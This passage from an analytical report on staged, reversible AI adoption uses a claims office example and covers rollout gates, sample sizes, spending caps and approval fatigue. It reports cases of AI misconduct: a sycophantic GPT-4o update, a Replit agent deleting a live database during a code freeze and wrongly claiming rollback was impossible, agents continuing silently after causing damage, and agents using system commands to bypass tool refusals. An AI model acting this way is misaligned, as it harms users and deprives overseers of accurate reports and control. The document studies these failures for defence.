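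Fisher and Hanemann accept that a need to learn by doing strengthens the case for some development, but they ask how much development that learning requires. An oil company can find out whether a field is worth exploiting by drilling a few exploratory wells. They think people can learn more about many environmental costs from research than from building. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the harder case where only an irreversible commitment brings new information, using genetically modified organisms as the example. It shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear.

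Claims processing is closer to the oil field. If using the AI on a tenth of claims for a year revealed the truth, the insurer could expect 32.3, almost as much as from full adoption with the option to go back. It should prefer the trial if keeping the manual process alongside full adoption would cost more than 2.7. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for regulators, who would choose whether to release a system immediately or run a restricted trial, then use what they learned to release or withdraw it.

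Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by use with learning by waiting. They assume that nobody can scale a technology back down and that the regulator does not know what the developer has learned or wants. Under these assumptions, the regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives. They also note that slower growth gives people time to develop remedies. Their proof does not determine where to set the cap for any real technology.

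Waiting also harms people. If the AI would settle an urgent claim in an hour instead of a week, each month of delay leaves more families without money for a hotel. The gain of 10 a year has to include the hardship these families would avoid. Otherwise, the calculation will favour the old process merely because people are used to its failures. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate change, where both the spending on prevention and the warming that happens while governments wait are irreversible. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that waiting can mean losing an opportunity altogether.

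Keeping the manual process may also reduce the gain from AI if, as with electrification, that gain depends on redesigning the work. Suppose the insurer could keep its old forms, files and job roles only by giving up half of the gain. It could then expect 15 over five years, the same as if it scrapped the process, so the ability to go back would be worth nothing. If it put off the redesign for only the first year, it could expect 31, and the ability to go back would still be worth 16.

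This timetable works if what the insurer learns about the model stays true. But the supplier may replace the model several times in five years, and lessons about one version may not apply to the next. Each major replacement restores some of the uncertainty and gives the insurer another reason to keep the ability to go back.

### How much standby capacity to keep

To decide how many people to keep for outages, the insurer can compare the cost of one more standby claims handler with the loss that handler would prevent. Option value is little help with this decision.

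Suppose each extra handler costs 5,000 a year in retainers and practice, and prevents a loss of 200,000 in emergency costs, compensation and lost customers in a year when the insurer needs that handler. The expected yearly saving is 200,000 times the chance of needing the handler that year, so it exceeds the cost when that chance is above 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5 per cent. The general rule is to add a unit of standby capacity as long as the yearly chance of needing it exceeds its yearly cost divided by the loss it prevents. Operations researchers use the same logic in the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come.

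The relevant chance is that of needing this particular handler, which is lower than the chance of an outage. Almost any long outage would need the first handler, but only an outage during a storm would need the fortieth. The insurer might estimate its needs like this:

| Handlers needed | Yearly chance of needing at least this many |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 30 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 1% |

The insurer would then keep about 30 handlers. Each added handler also prevents less loss than the one before, because the first handlers take the most urgent claims. In practice, the insurer might therefore keep somewhat fewer.

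The rule holds only if standby staff can do the job. If each handler had only a 50 per cent chance of being available and competent, the expected saving would halve, the threshold would rise to 5 per cent, and the insurer should keep only 20. If spending another 2,000 a year per handler on practice made them all dependable, each would cost 7,000, but the threshold would fall to 3.5 per cent, so the practice would be worth paying for.

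The cost of standby should include only what it adds to existing spending. Handlers who already decide difficult claims every day cost little to keep ready, although moving them to urgent claims delays their usual work. The loss should include claimants' losses as well as the insurer's costs.

Because the rule uses averages, it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 million as equal to a certain loss of 200,000. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 20 million should keep more capacity than the rule suggests. It also needs enough staff to stay within its impact tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption, even if the rule would justify fewer.

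### When nobody knows the probabilities

An insurer with three years of experience cannot measure a 2.5 per cent yearly risk. It would have a 93 per cent chance of three years without trouble if that were the true risk, and a 73 per cent chance if the risk were 10 per cent. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of which side of the threshold the insurer is on, and the insurer may have to look at outages across many firms and suppliers.

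Option value is just as sensitive. If the chance of harm falls from 20 to 2 per cent, the ability to go back is worth 2 instead of 20. One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies this rule to irreversible choices and reaches results similar to the standard ones, but with important differences in size. In the five-year example, the worst outcome is a loss of 125 without the ability to go back and 25 with it, so that ability is worth 100 rather than 20. Under this rule, though, the insurer would never adopt the AI, because staying with manual work loses nothing and the rule gives no weight to the likely gain.

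A board can instead calculate how likely harm must be for the manual process to be worth keeping. If keeping it for the first year costs 4 and a harmful AI would lose 100 over the following four years, the process is worth keeping when the chance of harm is above 4 per cent. Directors who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is above 4 per cent. If the AI could lose 250 a year instead of 25, the break-even chance would be 0.4 per cent. For rare but very large harms, directors may therefore have to decide whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and their judgement is least reliable for probabilities this small.

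## Introducing AI in stages with a working way back

Directors who cannot agree on how likely an AI system is to do harm can introduce it in stages and gather evidence while the old process still runs. The AI first runs alongside the staff without affecting any customer. It then decides a small share of real cases, and a larger share each time it passes a gate, a set of conditions the organisation fixed in advance. Finally, the organisation retires the old process. Going back gets harder at every stage, so the plan should name the events that trigger a rollback and the people who can order one.

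Before the imaginary claims office adopted AI, its staff decided all 1,000 claims a day. Its plan for the change might have looked like this:

| Stage | What to measure | What triggers rollback | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running, with no effect on customers | Claims on which the AI and staff disagree, and which of them was right | Nothing to undo; the AI stays at this stage if it makes more serious errors than staff | The claims manager approves going live |
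| 5 per cent of live claims | Serious errors, appeals, complaints and time taken | One emergency claim wrongly refused, or an error rate above a set limit | Any duty supervisor can stop the AI |
| 20, 50, then 80 per cent | The same for each type of claim, and how fast staff can take the work back | The same, or too few staff to absorb the returned claims | Any supervisor can stop it; a risk committee approves each expansion |
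| Retirement of the old process | Whether the remaining fallback meets the impact tolerance | A failed fallback exercise, or a major change of model | The board |

The last column makes stopping easier than expanding. A supervisor who sees something alarming on a Friday evening should be able to stop the system without waiting for a committee, but an expansion can wait until the committee meets. The committee should not consist of the managers who promised the savings.

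### Running in parallel

In parallel running, staff decide each claim as usual and the AI decides it too, but nobody acts on the AI's answer. Staff must not see that answer before deciding, or some will copy it. When the two disagree, a senior handler who doesn't know which answer came from the AI judges which was right.

This stage should last long enough to include difficult conditions, such as a storm. Managers will want to keep it short because the office is paying for its whole staff and the AI at the same time. But evidence costs least to collect at this stage, because people are still deciding every claim.

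Parallel running cannot reveal faults that appear only once the AI's decisions take effect. For example, claimants don't appeal against refusals they never receive, and fraudsters don't adapt to a system that isn't yet making payments.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose staff make a serious error, such as refusing a valid claim, in 1 per cent of cases, and the office wants to know whether the AI makes such errors in 2 per cent. It compares one group of claims decided by AI with an equal group decided by staff. The usual formula for the size of each group is

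n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the rates are really equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the formula gives about 2,300 claims in each group.

| Staff error rate | AI error rate to detect | Claims in each group | Working days at 50 AI claims a day | Working days at 200 a day |
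|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | about 590 | 12 | 3 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 | 46 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 | 470 | 118 |

Detecting rare errors requires far larger samples. If the AI decides 5 per cent of claims, the office would need almost two years to discover that the AI had doubled the error rate from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Someone must also determine the right answer for every claim in both groups. At 20 minutes each, checking 4,600 claims would take one person about 190 working days.

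Parallel running needs much less checking because the AI and staff decide the same claims. When they give the same answer, right or wrong, it adds equally to both error rates, so the office can compare the rates by checking only the disagreements. If their errors are independent, the office still needs about 2,300 claims to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, but it needs only one set, which it gets in less than three days. About 70 of those claims would produce disagreements, and real claims would produce more, since two handlers can reasonably settle on different sums. The office should therefore look for rare errors at this stage, before it reduces its staff.

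A small pilot can reveal a very large rise in errors but can't rule out a moderate one. With 250 claims in each group, the office has only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent. With 100 in each group, the AI's error rate would have to be about 10 per cent for the test to detect the rise reliably. A finding of "no significant difference" from a pilot of this size is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

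As with outages, a clean record is weak evidence that serious errors are rare. If an AI makes no serious errors in n cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The office would need about 3,000 claims without a serious error to conclude that the rate is below one in a thousand.

Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If the office runs the 5 per cent test after each of five equal batches and reacts to any positive result, its chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. That may be acceptable for a rollback trigger, since a false alarm only creates some extra manual work. The office shouldn't accept the same error rate at a gate, where a batch that looked good by chance would lead it to extend the AI to more customers.

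### Going live

The live claims should be a random sample of those the AI will eventually handle. If the office starts with only cracked windscreens, it will learn little about how the AI handles other claims. The office must also measure the kind of harm the AI might do, as OpenAI learned when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the release passed its checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched because users approved. Their approval was a poor safeguard because people often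 like flattery. The company had also tested several changes separately, and it suspects that they caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, and restoring the old model couldn't retract the advice some of them had already received. If the company had limited the release to a small share of users for those first few days, far fewer people would have used the faulty version. It has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

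Giving a new system a small share of live work limits harm only if its failures don't spread beyond that share. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country after a routine change to its communications network. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that instability spread to 17 of the agency's 22 en-route traffic centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing copper lines with fibre one site at a time and had already converted thousands of sites and connections, largely without interruption (L3Harris, 2026). The change that day affected a single circuit, but it triggered a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network.

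Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that officials have not linked the failure to AI, although the FAA had expanded an AI tool for planning air traffic nationwide three days earlier. A Microsoft outage in the same week also followed a routine change. The FAA's case is still relevant to AI because an office may connect many services to one model. A new version that handles 5 per cent of claims can disrupt the rest if it overloads a shared database or payment system. The office should therefore separate the trial from shared systems where it can, and limit how much traffic the AI can send to them.

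The ground stop also shows that people cannot undo a change until they know which one caused the trouble. US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the stop might have been shorter if L3Harris had found the fault sooner, according to the Associated Press' *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (2026). More than two weeks later, the explanations still differed. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said the change to fibre had made worse despite years of testing. The head of the FAA blamed a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre line, according to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). An office can make the cause of a fault easier to find by keeping a dated list of changes and not updating its model, forms and payment software in the same week.

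Security patches may need to move faster than this timetable allows. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls letting other organisations try a software patch first, but argues that organisations can no longer wait because attackers now exploit newly found flaws within days. An office can give urgent patches a faster route with fewer gates, as long as it can still restore the previous version. A more capable claims model is rarely this urgent and can follow the normal timetable.

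### Gates in practice

Utah has set unusually explicit conditions for reducing physician oversight of AI in medicine. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and after that checks only a sample.

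According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Before the company can apply to advance, it must meet the condition on patient numbers, the physicians must agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time, and the AI must have missed no "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as children and pregnant women. In the final stage, physicians audit at least 10 per cent of cases a month. After a severe adverse event, the company must pause autonomous prescribing and return to full physician review.

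A few hundred patients are enough to identify a poor system. If physicians would disagree with the AI 10 per cent of the time in the long run, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent agreement over 100 patients. But agreement may overstate accuracy, because the physicians are judging a prescription that the AI has already proposed. The hard-stop condition is also a weaker test than it seems, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can reveal a missed one. If 25 of 500 patients should trigger one and the AI catches them all, it could still miss up to 11 per cent of such patients in the long run.

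Larger samples make a gate much more selective. For another of the state's pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2 per cent has about a 44 per cent chance of passing the first gate but less than a 1 per cent chance of passing the second.

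A requirement based on total cases can also leave some types of case barely tested. Doctronic's pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, could originally advance after 250 prescriptions of any kind, even if very few were for some drugs. The state now requires 250 in each group of medications before that group can advance.

In Utah, the company proposes the benchmarks, but the AI office and the licensing regulator must approve them, and the AI office can end a pilot at any time. In April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter to the state about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, but the AI office declined. The board has only an advisory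 role, so the people most worried about a system may have no power to stop it.

Utah's way back also depends on having enough physicians. A company that employs only enough to review 10 per cent of prescriptions would suddenly face ten times as many reviews if it had to return to checking them all, or twenty times as many if two physicians had to approve each one. The rule works easily with 100 patients, but with 100,000 the company would have to keep a large reserve of physicians or stop serving most of its patients.

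Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that developers in California must test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy them. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. If a fault appears on average once in 100,000 miles, the chance that it will not appear during a phase is 61 per cent over 50,000 miles but less than 1 per cent over 500,000.

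The robotaxi company Waymo found such a fault after deployment. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 because its cars were mishandling construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, explains that the cars could enter a construction zone at speed because the software failed to recognise it or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software and resumed the rides.

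The problem recurred, and on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work. Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets.

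Waymo was able to pause commercial freeway rides while still carrying passengers on city streets. *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company will continue freeway testing with trained specialists. It could go back one stage because it had kept the people and procedures for that stage. The second pause suggests that the requirements for resuming service were too weak. After a rollback, an organisation should test the repaired system on many examples of the situation in which it failed, because ordinary driving, like ordinary claims, may contain very few.

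### Points of no return

Some steps prevent a return to the earlier way of working even if the software is easy to restore. A plan should list these steps separately, because people often take them for unrelated reasons, such as saving storage space or meeting a budget.

| Step | What the office loses | How to delay or limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting old records | Examples of how people decided claims, and the means to find the AI's mistakes | Archive the files, with the model version behind each decision, for as long as the law allows |
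| Changing data formats | The old software's ability to read new claims | Save each claim in both formats until the old process retires |
| Ending a contract | The contractor that took overflow work | Reduce the volume first, and pay for a right to restart |
| Dismissing staff | The people who would do the work | Reduce staff one gate behind the AI's expansion |
| The supplier withdraws a model version | The version that passed the gates | Test its replacement in parallel before the withdrawal date |

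Staff numbers deserve the closest attention. If the office cuts its staff in step with the AI's share of claims, a rollback at a 20 per cent share gives each remaining person a quarter more work, at 50 per cent twice as much, and at 80 per cent five times as much. If staff cuts stay one gate behind, the office still has enough people for 800 claims a day while it tests the AI on 500. The spare staff are expensive, but the office needs people to check the AI's decisions anyway. Some will leave once they hear that the old process is ending, so the office may have to pay them to stay until the gate.

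The office controls the first four steps but not the fifth. When a supplier withdraws a model, the replacement must go through parallel running again. The office can then compare it with the outgoing model, but it also needs people who can decide a sample of claims without seeing either model's answer. It must therefore keep some manual capacity unless it is willing to trust each new version untested. If the office can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, it avoids forced withdrawal but must maintain the model itself.

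### Restoring the organisation around the software

OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in a day because software did the work before and after the rollback. But if people processed claims before an AI system took over, reinstalling their old claims program restores only the software they used.

Suppose the AI is handling half of the office's claims when the office switches back to manual work. Hundreds of claims are partly finished, and nobody knows which garages the AI has already contacted. Handlers cannot approve large payments because the office gave that authority to the AI and lowered their limits. Garages send photographs through an automated link and no longer answer the phone. Customers who used to wait a week expect an answer within an hour. Even with enough people, the office has to assign the unfinished claims, restore payment limits, and tell garages and customers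 what will change. It also has to find and correct the AI's wrong decisions, though it may be too late to undo some of them.

The office might restore the software and payment limits in a day, but need weeks to clear the backlog and months to train new handlers. The rollback takes as long as the slowest essential task, so the office should compare that time, rather than the time to reinstall the software, with its impact tolerance.

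Most of these obstacles are hard to find by reviewing plans. Before each expansion, the office can return the AI's current share of claims to staff for a day and record what prevents them from finishing. At a 5 per cent share, staff would have 50 extra claims of a kind they were deciding themselves a month earlier. If they cannot finish those, the office is not ready to raise the AI's share to 20 per cent.

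## Limiting automated actions that cannot be undone

Returning claims to staff stops an AI system from making more mistakes, but it doesn't recall the letters and payments already sent. The damage can build up quickly if the system is an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. An organisation can limit this damage by sorting an agent's possible actions into four classes and restricting those hardest to undo.

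| Class of action | Example from a claims agent's work | What it takes to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fully undoable | Moves a claim to the wrong category in the office's own records | Restoring the saved earlier version |
| Undoable for a limited time | Deletes photographs of a damaged car, which stay in a recycle bin for 30 days | Noticing within 30 days |
| Correctable only by compensation | Books a claimant into the wrong hotel | Cancelling, paying the fee and booking again |
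| Permanent | Emails a claimant's medical report to a stranger | Nothing can make the report private again |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Refusing a claim fails the last condition once the claimant has read the letter, even though the refusal may look fully reversible in the database.

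The two researchers also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. That count is rough, since when Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, he agreed with 75 and chose a stricter class for 67.

Undoing a mistake can also destroy other people's work. In experiments, an agent changed a file, and a colleague then edited it. Restoring the whole file removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's edits. Merging the versions kept those edits if they were in a separate paragraph. If both had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

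A series of reversible steps can have a permanent result. Suppose the claims agent shortens the recycle bin's holding period from 30 days to one, then deletes a folder of photographs. The office could reverse either step that afternoon, but two days later the photographs would be gone. A control that checks each action separately might allow both.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system, the agent deleted the system's database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back, as Jack Vanlightly recounts on his blog.

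According to The Stack, Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin could have lost the data by believing the agent, so staff need recovery instructions that don't come from the system that caused the damage. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from live ones and to improve rollback.

Other users have lost data for good. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Another user permanently lost personal data that had no backup. A third lost only the work not yet in Git, which stores successive versions of code.

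Where the researchers could tell what happened afterwards, 31 per cent of cases were easy to recover from, often with Git, and 29 per cent took substantial effort, such as restoring backups. In 40 per cent, some of the loss was permanent. People probably post about disasters more often than about near misses, so these shares may overstate how often damage is permanent. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so an office cannot rely on an agent to report the problem.

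### Hiding, delaying and compensating

A common protection against deletion is to hide the data first and erase it later. This fails if nobody notices the data is missing before it is erased, or if the agent can empty the recycle bin. It also doesn't protect against overwriting, which was slightly more common than deletion in the cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed. The office therefore needs to keep both deleted records and earlier versions of existing ones where the agent cannot change them. It also needs a way to erase data permanently when a claimant has a legal right to erasure.

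Delayed execution holds an action before it takes effect. The office could hold refusal letters until the evening, when a handler looks through them. The delay achieves nothing if the handler doesn't look. A similar delay on emergency payments would harm a family that needs a hotel room that night.

Holding actions back also lets software check a whole task at once. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a computer fault, reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they may reveal the key. The Cordon system holds outward actions until it has traced the information behind them. In the developers' test, it stopped all 45 harmful tasks, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14.

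*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which holds permanent actions until the rest of a task has succeeded. In a test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. This works only if someone has labelled sending an email as permanent. If they label it reversible, the system sends the email at once.

A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings, though the hotel may charge a fee. Compensation can also fail completely, for instance if the recipient of a mistaken payment has already spent it and cannot repay it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that a 2025 system called SagaLLM assumes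 a compensating action exists, but permanent actions have none.

### Caps and separate credentials

A spending cap limits the loss even when nobody knows what will go wrong. Suppose an agent can pay up to 200 at a time and make 300 payments an hour, and staff take four hours to notice that it is paying false claims. It could lose up to 200 × 300 × 4 = 240,000. An hourly budget of 5,000 would limit the loss to 20,000.

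Small details can weaken a spending cap. If the budget resets on the hour, an agent that goes wrong at 9:50 and runs until 13:50 can use five hourly budgets and lose 25,000. A limit on spending in any 60-minute period avoids this. Ten agents with separate budgets could lose 200,000 between them, so the office should also cap their combined spending. Because a fault that stays just under the hourly limit could continue for weeks, the office needs daily and monthly limits too.

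A budget of 5,000 an hour allows only 25 payments of 200. A storm that brought 600 urgent claims in an eight-hour day would require 75 payments an hour. Staff must be able to raise the limit quickly, but the agent must not be able to raise it itself. A spending cap also doesn't limit wrongful refusals, which cost the insurer nothing at first. The office could separately cap the number of refusals an agent issues in an hour and pass the rest to staff.

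Separate credentials (passwords or digital keys) limit which systems an agent can reach. An agent that drafts letters doesn't need credentials for the payment system, and an agent that tests new software can work on a copy of the database. Such limits are more reliable than instructions or lists of forbidden commands. Zhong and colleagues found that when a built-in tool refused to read or delete a file, agents often used an ordinary system command to do it.

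This protection fails if the agent can find a more powerful credential, perhaps in an unlocked settings file. It also fails if staff get tired of the restrictions and give the agent full access, much as the Cursor user turned off delete protection. The office can reduce the temptation to do this by granting extra access for one task and withdrawing it automatically afterwards.

### Approval fatigue

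Human approval becomes a weaker protection against harmful permanent actions as requests pile up, because people pay less attention to each one. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* notes that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

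A test with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default for many customers, so it had a commercial interest in them. The classifier also let 116 commands through, which is too many if any could do permanent damage.

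Reviewers' attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The researchers could not measure the quality of the AI's code, so some of the rise may reflect better code.

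People seem to pay more attention when a request covers a whole piece of work. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that some experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

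The claims office could therefore ask for approval of the plan, and after that only before a permanent action. The second request should state the action's effect in plain words, such as "send this medical report to this address", and whether anyone could reverse it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing recoverability in permission requests.

Sorting actions by reversibility won't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary work and counted the requests that different rules would have triggered. Their reversibility-based rule would have triggered 1,904, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that required approval before any change. In 29 recorded attacks, their rule would have triggered a request before the harmful action every time, while the simpler rule would have missed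 11. The difference in missed attacks came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A rule that required approval only for the most severe actions would have triggered 1,087 requests but missed 20 of the attacks.

### How well agents can undo their work

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early alternative to approving every step. An agent would act first, and a person would then check the result and undo it if it was wrong, since results are often easier to judge than code. If an action couldn't be undone, the system would limit the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

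Later systems can undo changes to files fairly well. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files and working history at each step, so the agent can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised the success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent. When only the working history was restored, success fell to 43.9 per cent, possibly because the agent no longer had a record of the changes it had made to the files. The full system also rescued 30 per cent of 50 runs that had got stuck, compared with 8 per cent when the agent simply kept trying. It cannot reverse anything outside the agent's own folder, such as a request sent to another company's computer.

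Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent found and reversed the damage. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject it. Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a password, so the file system asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

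Agents succeed much less often when they change an outside service and don't know whether the change went through. Suppose the claims agent requests a payment and the bank makes it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated business services. Two small models completed 83.5 per cent of tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Google's more capable Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21 per cent when it simply retried.

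The remedy was to change the services rather than the agent. If each request carries a unique reference and the service ignores repeats, a retry does no harm. Once every service in the test worked this way, Gemini and a second commercial model together recovered in 97 per cent of cases. References did not help when a change with several parts failed halfway. On four such tasks, retrying never worked, and checking the service's state first worked in 26 per cent of cases. An office should therefore ask whether its bank recognises repeated requests before letting an agent make payments.

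Mohammadi and colleagues combined several of these methods in one system and tested it with a 30 per cent chance that each tool call would fail. The system completed 57 per cent of retail customer-service tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, while most alternatives completed between 0 and 7 per cent. A simpler method that restarted from saved checkpoints reached 53 per cent, but a test of 30 tasks is too small to show which of the two is better.

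An agent could also avoid actions it cannot reverse, but then it gets less done. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 for irreversible to 1 for exactly reversible. It gives a sequence the score of its least reversible action and blocks the sequence if that score is below 0.8. In tests of six models in three kinds of customer service, performance improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations, and the stronger models often did worse. The tests measured completed tasks rather than harm prevented, so they don't show how much safety, if any, the blocking added.

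### Measuring reversibility in reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues' scoring system needs a person to list in advance which actions have an inverse. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, have tried to calculate reversibility instead. A simple method penalises an agent when it can no longer return to its starting point. But once the agent has done something irreversible, such as shredding a file, the penalty does not increase if it shreds more files, so the method no longer discourages further damage.

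Krakovna and colleagues proposed a finer measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They compare the agent's current situation with a baseline, the situation that would have followed if the agent had just done nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

Here a state is one possible arrangement of the world, and R is how easily the agent can reach state s from a given situation. Each additional file the agent shreds puts more states out of reach and raises the penalty. Because the baseline is inaction, the agent incurs no penalty for irreversible changes that would have happened anyway, such as a person eating a meal, so it has no reason to prevent them.

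The researchers do not present their measure as a complete solution, because it may create bad incentives they have not considered. It is also hard to apply outside small simulated worlds. Nobody can list every state that an insurer, its customers and their banks could be in, or calculate how easily an agent could move between them. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) avoids the full calculation by training a model to estimate from experience how hard each change is to reverse. But such a model needs examples to learn from, and an office cannot let an agent email medical reports to strangers just to produce training data. Even a perfect measure of reversibility would not show how much each loss matters. The average above weights every state equally, so someone still has to decide that losing a home is worse than losing a draft letter.

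## Writing and equipping a process that runs without AI

Limits on an AI agent reduce the harm it can do, but customers still need answers while it is switched off. An organisation therefore has to write down how people will do the work and give them what they need to do it. Suppose a shorter form and a lighter check on small claims let the claims office staff decide 400 claims a day by hand instead of 300. The office still has to choose which 400 to decide, how to pay them, and what to do about the other 600.

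### What the process contains

The plan starts with a minimum service level based on the office's impact tolerance. For example, the office might commit to deciding 400 claims a day, including every urgent claim that arrives that day. The plan should also list the work that will stop, such as routine file reviews, so that the people who normally do it can handle claims.

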